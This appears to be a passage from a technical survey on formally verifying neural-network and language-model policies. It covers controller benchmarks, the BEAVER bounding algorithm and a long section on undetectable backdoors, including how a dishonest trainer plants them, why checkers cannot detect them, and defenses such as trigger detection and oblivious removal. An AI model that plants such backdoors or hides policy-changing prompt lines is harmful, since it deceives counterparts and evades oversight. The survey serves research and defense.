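The true range shrinks while the calculated one grows, and after one round the calculation can no longer rule out the counterpart signing. Expressing every round in terms of the starting gap would avoid the error here. CLIPPER, a verifier developed by Akinwande and colleagues, similarly treats all the steps as one long calculation. Its branch and bound splits the ranges of the environment's states as well as the neurons.

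ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify systems acting over time, has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of these results.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
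| Keep a safe distance behind a braking car | 5 layers of 20 | 50 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Steer around an obstacle, standard training | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 seconds, CORA in 412 |
| The same task, training for robustness | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
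| Dock a spacecraft without going too fast | 2 layers of 256 | 40 | No tool proved it |

In the braking example, both cars start at about 30 meters per second, between 79 and 100 meters apart. The controller must keep a gap of at least 10 meters plus the distance its own car travels in 1.4 seconds. The proof covers the first five seconds after the car in front starts to brake.

The size of the starting set matters as much as the time limit. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only after the range of each of six starting values was cut to a hundredth of its original width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart and makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, CORA's proof covered about 2.6% of the original volume.

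VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend, shows how much a verification result depends on the model of the environment. It has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft for ten seconds. A pilot who follows an advisory can choose between several accelerations, and the original specification covers all of them. The tools simplified this by always using either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

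| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 feet per second | Refuted | Refuted |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with another. Neither proof covers a pilot who varies the choice from second to second.

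The result of a check can also depend on how often the controller is assumed to act. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a certain range on time, while a fourth, immrax, found a violation. The first three have the controller act every 0.05 seconds, as the task specifies, but immrax models it as acting continuously.

The competition's controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can analyze larger networks in isolation. Akinwande and colleagues state that current solvers can't handle the network sizes and dynamics that autonomous systems need.

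### Agents with memory

A policy may remember earlier steps. Recurrent networks do this by passing numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. The checker then has to track both the environment and the hidden state, and an invariant has to cover both.

Hosseini and colleagues verify such agents against specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, a specification might require an agent to eventually reach a target and stay there. They prove that checking whether an agent meets a specification is decidable if the specification covers only a fixed number of steps ahead, and undecidable in general otherwise.

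An invariant can prove that something always holds. To disprove that something eventually happens, it is enough to find a "lasso", a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal and can therefore repeat forever. Some runs never reach the goal but contain no lasso. In the bargaining example, if we never move our demand, the counterpart never signs, but the exact gap never repeats. The invariant "the gap is above 10" proves that the counterpart never signs.

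Hosseini and colleagues tested three policies that balance a pole on a cart. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, they proved that the pole stays balanced forever. Proving that it stays within 18 degrees of upright took about 12 seconds. They refuted the same kind of claim for a policy with one layer of 16. For a policy with one layer of 32, two of four checks did not finish within the limit of 10,000 seconds. The proofs apply to a pole that starts upright in the middle of the track, and they replace the curved functions in the laws of motion with flat pieces.

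Another test used a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons that lands a spacecraft in unpredictable wind. It checked whether the craft's tilt would be below a given angle after a certain number of steps. The table gives the range of times in seconds for three angles, with two older methods for comparison.

| Steps ahead | Method from 2019 | Method from 2023 | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
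| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

The new method simplifies the problem with bound propagation before calling a mixed-integer solver. This saves a lot of time, but checking ten steps still takes several minutes.

In a last experiment, two or four agents had to spread out over landmarks. Each agent had its own recurrent policy with two layers of eight neurons. The verifier had every agent's weights, so it didn't have to consider moves that no agent would make. Even so, verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and the experiment stopped at nine.

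## Language-model policies

A counterpart that negotiates by email might use a language model as its policy. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model calculates the probability that each token comes next. The software around it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The response ends when the software picks an end marker or reaches a length limit.

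With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. No computer could check them all, and there is no agreed way to select a small part of the set for a proof. For an image, the verifier can use a neighborhood of pictures that look alike. This is harder for text, because replacing one token can turn "we accept" into "we refuse", while a paraphrase can replace every token and keep the meaning. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a usable and meaningful neighborhood for text as an open problem.

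The random choice of tokens also changes the specification from "the counterpart accepts" to, for example, "the counterpart accepts with probability at least 0.9". Each new token becomes part of the next input, so writing a 500-token response takes 500 passes through the network. The biggest network in the verification competition has 138 million parameters, while even small language models now have billions.

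Checking a single prompt is much easier, because the agent has no set of inputs to cover and can use the weights to calculate the exact probability of any response. If the model gives "We" a probability of 0.8, then "accept" 0.9, then the end marker 0.5, the response "We accept" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. Without the weights or these probabilities, the agent would have to estimate this probability by sampling many replies.

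### The BEAVER algorithm

Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable responses would give the exact probability that the model complies. But there are 10^160 possible responses of 32 tokens, too many to examine them all. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) starts with the most probable responses and keeps track of the total probability of those it hasn't examined.

The user supplies a prompt and an oracle, a program that checks whether a complete response satisfies a rule. BEAVER then builds a token trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token. Each node represents the beginning of a response and stores the probability that the model produces it. The leaves form the frontier, which consists of complete responses that satisfy the rule, complete responses that violate it, and unresolved leaves. The unresolved leaves are unfinished responses and complete ones that the oracle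 hasn't checked yet.

BEAVER starts with an empty response and repeats these steps:

1. Take the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
2. If it is a complete response, ask the oracle and move the leaf to the satisfying or violating group.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model once and replace the leaf with one new leaf for each possible next token, including the end marker.
4. Update the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the satisfying leaves, and the upper bound also includes the unresolved ones.

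It stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of model runs.

Suppose we make an offer, and the rule is that the response must not contain the word "no". With a tolerance of 0.05, BEAVER might proceed like this:

| Leaf | Probability | What BEAVER does | Bounds afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 1.00 | Runs the model: "Agreed" 0.65, "No" 0.30, "Well" 0.05 | 0 to 1 |
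| "Agreed" | 0.65 | Runs the model: end marker 0.60, "if" 0.05 | 0 to 1 |
| "Agreed", complete | 0.60 | Asks the oracle: satisfies | 0.6 to 1 |
| "No" | 0.30 | Runs the model: end marker 0.30 | 0.6 to 1 |
| "No", complete | 0.30 | Asks the oracle: violates | 0.6 to 0.7 |

"Agreed if" and "Well" remain unresolved, with a total probability of 0.1. The probability of compliance is therefore between 0.6, if every way of continuing them violates the rule, and 0.7, if every way satisfies it.

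The bounds are sound because every possible response either is a leaf or continues exactly one unfinished leaf. Running the model on a leaf only divides its probability among the new leaves, so the bounds don't change. A verdict from the oracle either raises the lower bound or lowers the upper one. The user can therefore stop at any time and still have valid bounds. The proof assumes that the model eventually stops writing, which a length limit guarantees.

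Real vocabularies have around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable next tokens at each step. It adds the probability of the discarded tokens to the upper bound, so the bounds remain valid.

Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order reaches a given tolerance with fewer model runs. The beginning of a response is at least as probable as any continuation of it. Any method of this kind must therefore run the model on every unfinished beginning more probable than the tolerance, and BEAVER runs it on no others. For a tolerance of 0.001, fewer than 1,000 beginnings of any one length can be that probable, so a 32-token limit means fewer than 32,000 runs, whatever the vocabulary size.

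The tolerance applies to each leaf separately, and the probabilities of many small leaves can add up. In a worked example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a model writes commands for a computer. Each unresolved leaf has a probability below 0.08, but their probabilities total 0.33, so the bounds are 0.58 and 0.91. A counterpart that expresses the same decision in thousands of different ways can leave the bounds far apart even if its decision never varies. The agent can reduce this problem by asking for a one-word answer.

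### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. One task checked whether a model reveals a real email address from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. The others checked for insecure code and toxic language. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke violations, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

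A prompt counted as safe if the probability of compliance was at least 0.9, risky if it was lower, and undecided if the bounds on that probability fell on both sides of 0.9. The table compares BEAVER with a method that samples responses, using averages over the five models.

| Task | Length limit | Undecided, BEAVER | Undecided, sampling | Model runs per prompt, BEAVER | Time per prompt, BEAVER |
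|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 6% | 6% | 19 | 3.5 seconds |
| Secure code | 32 tokens | 46% | 59% | 1,139 | 133 seconds |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 21% | 78% | 538 | 123 seconds |

BEAVER processed 32 prompts at a time, so it finished all 300 prompts of a task in less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two for the largest model.

The sampling method is also sound. It generates whole responses at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the satisfying or violating total. But it runs the model again for every token of every sample, and repeated responses add nothing to either total. On the email task, its verdicts were nearly the same as BEAVER's but took 13 times as many model runs. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the runs.

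The order of the search probably doesn't explain all of the difference on toxicity. The toxicity oracle rejects a response if any beginning of it is toxic, and BEAVER applies this test after every token. A single test can therefore reject every continuation of a toxic beginning, while the sampling method classifies one complete response at a time.

A lower tolerance settles more prompts but requires many more model runs. For the smallest model on secure code, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of model runs from 219 to 6,126.

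*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches for violations more directly. It finds a direction in the model's internal values that is associated with harmful responses and uses it to choose which branches to explore. The method then adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses it finds, so the total is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm even if the direction is unreliable. A lower bound can prove that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. In four tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, with a budget based on BEAVER's model runs, the method left 30 to 44 of 50 prompts undecided, compared with 3 to 21 for BEAVER.

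### One prompt and one judge

BEAVER's bounds apply to one exact prompt, so even adding a comma would require a new check. An agent that has the counterpart's weights can still use BEAVER to check a message before sending it, if the agent knows everything else the counterpart's model will read along with the message.

Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts for each task at random from a collection of several thousand, so they can use the number of risky ones to estimate the risk across the whole collection. For the email task, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection is risky for each model. This estimate doesn't cover prompts outside the collection, which another agent can choose.

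The proofs also depend on the oracle. The toxicity oracle was a classifier, the code oracle was a set of pattern-matching rules, and the email oracle looked for any of 3,294 listed addresses. BEAVER proves bounds on how often the responses pass these tests, so if the toxicity classifier misjudges a response, the bounds include the mistake. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification.

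Long responses are another problem because the number of possible beginnings grows quickly with length. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 such chains for each of ten prompts per task and applied BEAVER only to the answer after each chain. For one model, nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A bound on the answer after one chain may therefore not hold when the model reasons about the same prompt again.

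### Model checking

Some rules concern how a response develops, for example that the text never turns hostile within the next ten tokens. Model checkers are programs that check such rules on systems with finitely many states. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies one to a tree of possible responses, using rules written in a temporal logic that includes probabilities.

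To keep the tree of possible continuations small, the tool LLMChecker selects the most probable next tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has k tokens. All other tokens lead to a dead-end state. In one test, Mistral-7B continued the words "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The tree had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took 13 hours. LLMChecker calculated a 3.65% probability that the text would lean toward male terms.

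This figure is exact for the reduced tree but only a lower bound for the model. If the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each of five steps, the tree covers 0.8^5, or 33%, of the total, and the omitted responses might also lean toward male terms. For the same reason, a result of zero doesn't prove that the model never produces such text. BEAVER avoids this problem by including the omitted probability in its upper bound.

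### Regions of sentence embeddings

Researchers can prove something about many prompts at once by checking a region of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. In the competition's safeNLP test set, these regions are boxes, and the network being checked is a classifier with only about 4,000 parameters. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the embeddings.

*NLP Verification* (2024) calls the mismatch between regions of embedding space and real sentences the embedding gap. It measures the gap by generating new versions of a sentence and testing whether they fall inside the region. Properties are easier to prove over smaller regions, but these usually contain fewer of the new versions.

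Kezins and colleagues apply a similar method to classifiers that screen text for toxicity. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked only the last layer of each. This layer computes one weighted sum of its inputs and flags the text if the sum is high enough. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each model, drew boxes around the resulting points, and calculated the lowest sum in each box, which is always at a corner. Every box contained a point that the classifier would treat as harmless.

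Kezins and colleagues say it is impossible to turn such a point back into a prompt, so the result doesn't show whether any real toxic text gets past the classifier. A successful proof would also have left out many toxic texts. In a test with the Llama-based classifier, a box drawn around 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23 of the 100 others that the researchers had held back.

### The theory of transformer verification

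Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to look up information elsewhere in the text. Unlike a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs, a transformer can process texts of any length, so even questions about a single pass can be undecidable.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any text makes a given transformer encoder output 1, and shows how the problem's difficulty depends on the assumptions. These encoders classify a text instead of writing a response.

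| Length of the text | Arithmetic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Precision grows slowly with the length | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, n written in unary | Any computable arithmetic | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, n written in binary | Any computable arithmetic | NEXP-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits per value | Decidable but NEXP-hard |

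The undecidability proof uses tiling puzzles. The encoder's input text lists the tiles of a triangle row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The puzzle's rules specify the first and last tiles and which tiles may be next to each other. The encoder uses attention to compare each tile with its neighbors and outputs 1 only if the whole triangle follows the rules. Deciding whether any text makes it output 1 therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution of any size, which no algorithm can do for every puzzle.

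This proof requires the encoder to receive detailed information about each token's position. It also uses hardmax, a simplified form of attention that considers only the best-matching positions. Real models generally use softmax, which gives every position some weight, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their undecidability and hardness results hold for softmax.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers whose attention selects exactly one position. It proves that, even with fixed precision, it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, or whether two of them accept the same texts. EXPSPACE-complete problems can be solved with an exponential amount of memory, but provably not in polynomial time. An agent would face the second problem if the counterpart replaced its model and claimed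 that nothing had changed. The length of the shortest text that one of these transformers accepts can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size.

A language model in use has a maximum prompt length and finite precision, so questions about a single forward pass are decidable. In principle, a computer could answer them by trying every prompt, but there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens alone, so this would take too much computation.

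### Parts of the policy outside the weights

An agent that has the counterpart's weights doesn't have its whole policy, because the same model can act very differently depending on its system prompt, the text that the operator places before every conversation. The counterpart could hand over its weights but leave out a prompt line instructing the model to reject every offer after Friday. If the agent runs BEAVER without that line, the resulting bounds apply to a different policy from the one the counterpart is using.

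Decoding settings determine how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. The most common setting, temperature, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4, the policy accepts 60% of the time at T = 1, 69% at T = 0.5 and 55% at T = 2. If the software always takes the most probable token, the policy always accepts.

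The sampling temperature can also affect what a test finds. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to the same prompt at two temperatures, they found no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. BEAVER's published bounds apply only to a temperature of 1.

Many agents also store notes from earlier conversations and look up documents, and the software adds this text to the prompt. Stored memory can change after the agent finishes its check, so a proof about the current prompt may not apply to later ones. If the memory can grow without limit, a model may be able to perform any computation, and questions about its long-run behavior can then be undecidable, as they are for a network that runs a counter program. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that a fixed limit on output length makes an exact filter for forbidden outputs possible in principle.

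Tools are programs that carry out the model's requests, such as making a payment. Because they are ordinary code, the agent may be able to prove things about them without examining the model. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes verifying the tools and the code that passes requests to them, while treating the language model as an adversary that might request anything. If the payment code rejects every transfer above 100 dollars, a proof of this limit holds for any weights, system prompt or memory.

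The proof covers only payments that go through the verified code. The model could still persuade a person to send more money by other means. The proof also cannot show that the counterpart will pay what it owes, because that depends on whether the model requests the payment.

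## Hidden triggers that inspection of the weights can miss

A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Suppose the counterpart's network reads hundreds of numbers about an offer, and the counterpart can influence some of them, such as a delivery date. With a backdoor, the counterpart could turn an acceptance into a refusal by slightly changing a few of these numbers, while the network responds normally to all other offers.

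*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a network and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn an input into a nearby one on which the network makes the opposite decision. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier, who then sells customers advice on which digits of an application to change. The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the trigger.

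### What "undetectable" means

Undetectability compares backdoored networks with the networks that some honest training method produces. Suppose somebody flips a coin and hands the agent's checker either a clean network or a backdoored one. A checker that always answers "clean" is right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient checker does noticeably better. Formally, for every checker that runs in polynomial time,

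|Pr["clean" on a clean network] − Pr["clean" on a backdoored network]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. Here n is a security parameter, such as the length of the key. Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability. The two kinds of network may still differ, and a checker with unlimited time might tell them apart, just as it could break a cipher by trying every key.

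The guarantee also depends on what the checker has. A checker with query access (the "black-box" setting) can only choose inputs and observe outputs, while one with full-weights access ("white-box") also has the architecture, every weight and the training data. An agent that holds its counterpart's weights is in the white-box setting. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that undetectability is strictly stronger in this setting, because a checker with the weights can also run every query.

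### The theorems

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the 2022 results to other kinds of network. The table lists the main theorems.

| Source | Networks | The checker has | Undetectable if |
|---|---|---|---|
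| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Any | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Random Fourier features, one hidden layer | All weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Random ReLU features, one hidden layer | All weights | The planted clique problem is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, if the trainer obfuscates the result | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
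| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two other constraints | All weights | No assumption needed |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two very large primes is a likely example, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. If one-way functions exist, every training method has a backdoored version that no efficient checker can detect by querying the trained network. The backdoor is also non-replicable: seeing it in use doesn't help an observer trigger it on new inputs. An agent that reads the weights may notice the backdoor and could refuse the deal on suspicion, but it can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ.

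The second theorem concerns random Fourier features, a method that fills one hidden layer with random weights, applies a cosine to each weighted sum and trains only the output layer. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient checker can recognize the backdoor, even with the weights and the training data. One such problem is finding the shortest vector in a regular, many-dimensional grid of points, and encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. Triggering the backdoor requires changing at most d^ε of the d inputs, for any chosen ε above zero. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 1/4, that is at most 10 inputs.

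The ReLU version relies on the planted clique problem, which is to find a large group of mutual friends hidden in an otherwise random network of friendships. In both versions, the hidden layer keeps its random weights. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open how far such a backdoor could survive such training.

Bogdanov and colleagues note another weakness of the Fourier backdoor. People without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the planted ones. Any method for finding such changes must also work on clean networks, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power, and clean networks of this type are also vulnerable to such changes.

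Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing how the program behaves. A company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a network is obfuscated this way after training, by any training method, it can contain a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable from the weights. They extend the idea to language models, assuming a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text.

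In their theorem, Kalavasis and colleagues compare backdoored networks with clean networks that are also obfuscated, so an agent can avoid the problem by accepting only networks that are not obfuscated. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient for practical use.

Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks without obfuscation, under three conditions:

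- the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers
- the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much
- the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range

Their backdoor provides a distant input that produces almost the same output as the original, rather than flipping the decision on a nearby input. If the network scores contracts, a contract with every term changed could get nearly the original score.

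This result holds even against a checker with unlimited computing time. The gap between the two probabilities is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the gap is 0.01, no checker can guess correctly more than 50.5% of the time. The guarantee is this strong because clean networks of this type almost always have such pairs of inputs too. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, only the dishonest trainer can feasibly find these pairs, and the weights contain almost no trace of what the trainer knows.

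Two other papers from 2026 study networks closer to those in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* proves undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers, but only when the backdoored network is compared with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights. The proof also assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also studies modern classifiers, and its evidence comes from tests against several existing defenses.

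### What this means for certification

Where a backdoor is undetectable, no efficient program can certify every clean network of some type as free of triggers and reject the backdoored ones, because that program would be a detector. For the same reason, an efficient certifier that passes 95% of the clean networks must also pass almost exactly 95% of the backdoored ones. A sound certifier never passes a backdoored network, so if it is efficient, it can pass only a negligible share of the clean ones. It will return "unknown" nearly every time, even when the counterpart is honest.

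Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues draw the same conclusion for training methods that aim at robustness. Even if a method guaranteed that no small change to an input could flip a network's decision, an undetectable backdoor for that method would produce networks that look the same as the robust ones but whose decision on every input can be flipped by a small change.

The agent could instead ask for proof of how the counterpart trained the network. Proof that it ran the agreed method on the agreed data isn't enough, because a trainer using random Fourier features can plant the backdoor by controlling only the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply these numbers, or that several parties generate them together. Proving that the training was correct takes much more work than the training itself. It also requires both sides to agree on the method before training,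 which is impossible if the counterpart trained its policy years ago.

### The difference from NP-hardness

With an undetectable backdoor, the counterpart can run an efficient program that produces a new hard-to-check network each time, along with the key to its backdoor. No efficient checker does much better than guessing on these networks, even if its designer knows exactly how the program works. NP-hardness alone doesn't give the counterpart a way to produce such networks.

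*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a worst-case result for triggers made of fixed values at fixed input positions that force a certain decision whatever the other inputs are. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a trigger is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and coNP and is probably larger than either. The checker has to find the trigger values and also prove that they force the decision for every setting of the other inputs.

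The cryptographic theorems need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, such as the existence of one-way functions. One-way functions can't exist if P = NP, and they might not exist even if P ≠ NP, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on average.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

An agent may not need to know whether the whole network has a backdoor, as long as it can tell whether a particular input triggers one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

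1. The attacker chooses a class member f (the clean function) and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. It can read the complete description of the function.

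With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which members of the class can produce every combination of yes and no. For example, a class might contain, for each value of t, the policy that signs if the gap between two demands is at most t dollars and refuses otherwise. For a single gap, some of these policies sign and others refuse. But for any two gaps, such as $5 and $8, no policy refuses the smaller and signs the larger, so the VC dimension is 1.

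The defender wins by relearning the function. It draws a set of random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with new sets and takes a majority vote. If the function was altered on only a few inputs, most sets contain none of them, so the vote usually gives the clean answer. The defender then detects the trigger when the suspect function's answer differs from the vote. This defense is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions.

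Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, a random string of bits has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a leaf 40 or more questions deep. An alteration that affects very few inputs must involve a deep leaf, so the defender can reject any input that reaches one. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

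However, Christiano and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense works for all circuits of polynomial size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defense would then work for all neural networks either. The game also requires the attacker's method to work for a random trigger. The defender's task is impossible without this condition, which a real attacker need not meet because it can choose its own trigger.

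*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a related result for backdoors that enter a network only through the labels of its training examples. If a network can learn to recognize the trigger from labeled examples, a defender with equally many such examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. An attacker can't use this method to implant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

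Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One secret rule depended on a single position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Another rule mixed all 16 numbers using a secret key, and both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

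This is a limited rebuttal, because the cryptographic backdoors aren't inserted through labels, and a counterpart that chooses its own weights doesn't have to use labels either. The defender also needs representative examples of the trigger, which a counterpart is unlikely to provide.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user can remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The methods need only query access, and their only security assumption is about the task, not the network.

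Suppose an untrusted supplier provides a network for pricing contracts, and the correct price of a contract is close to a weighted sum of its terms plus a constant. To price one contract, the user picks two random contracts that lie on a straight line with it, runs the network on them, and extrapolates from their prices. The user repeats this with other lines and takes the median. The network must be accurate on nearly all contracts to be useful, so the supplier can't have corrupted many of the random ones. This makes the result reliable even if the supplier chose the contract being priced.

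But the extrapolation magnifies errors. For contracts with 100 terms, the basic method guarantees a price within 20 dollars of the correct one if the network is accurate to within one cent on nearly all contracts. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials, and another method that produces an entire clean model for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

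Simpler methods of removal are less reliable. The user can average the network's outputs over random points near the input, but this protects only against triggers that change the input by less than the distance over which the user averages. A supplier who knows that distance can design a trigger that makes a larger change. Further training may not remove the trigger either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent of similar size, with one extra layer, that gradient descent (the standard training procedure) leaves unchanged.

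All of these methods protect whoever runs the network. An agent bargaining with a counterpart can clean its own copy of the counterpart's network, but the counterpart will keep running the original unless it agrees to switch. The method for prices also assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on the network, but the counterpart's own policy determines whether it will sign.

### Where proofs still hold

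These theorems don't invalidate a proof from a sound verifier. If the verifier proves that a decision stays the same throughout a box of inputs, no trigger inside the box can change it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) lists proof of absence within a bounded region as the strength of formal verification, and poor scaling to large models as its weakness. For ACAS Xu, verifiers can settle properties that cover practically every input, so they can find or rule out a trigger that violates those properties almost anywhere in the input space. For the network types in the theorems, however, a fast verifier will fail to prove robustness in boxes large enough to contain a trigger, even when the network has no backdoor.

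There is also no evidence that ordinary training produces cryptographic backdoors. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that their obfuscated construction would arise this way, but much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, because people can't work out how it computes its answers. They suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might then give a defender enough information to find the trigger, but an agent that receives only the finished weights doesn't have that information.

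## What study of a network's internals can establish

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights and internal values, which algorithm the network runs. Knowing the algorithm can shorten a proof. Once an agent recognizes that the two-neuron counterpart computes the gap between two demands, the agent can conclude that the largest gap in a square of offers is at a corner, without checking any on/off patterns. That network is small enough to read easily. For a larger, trained network, the agent has to find the algorithm first and then turn that understanding into a proof.

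### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers, trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences right.

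Attention determines how much weight each number in the sequence gets. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47. The network then copies each number into the output in proportion to its weight, so its answer is nearly always the largest number.

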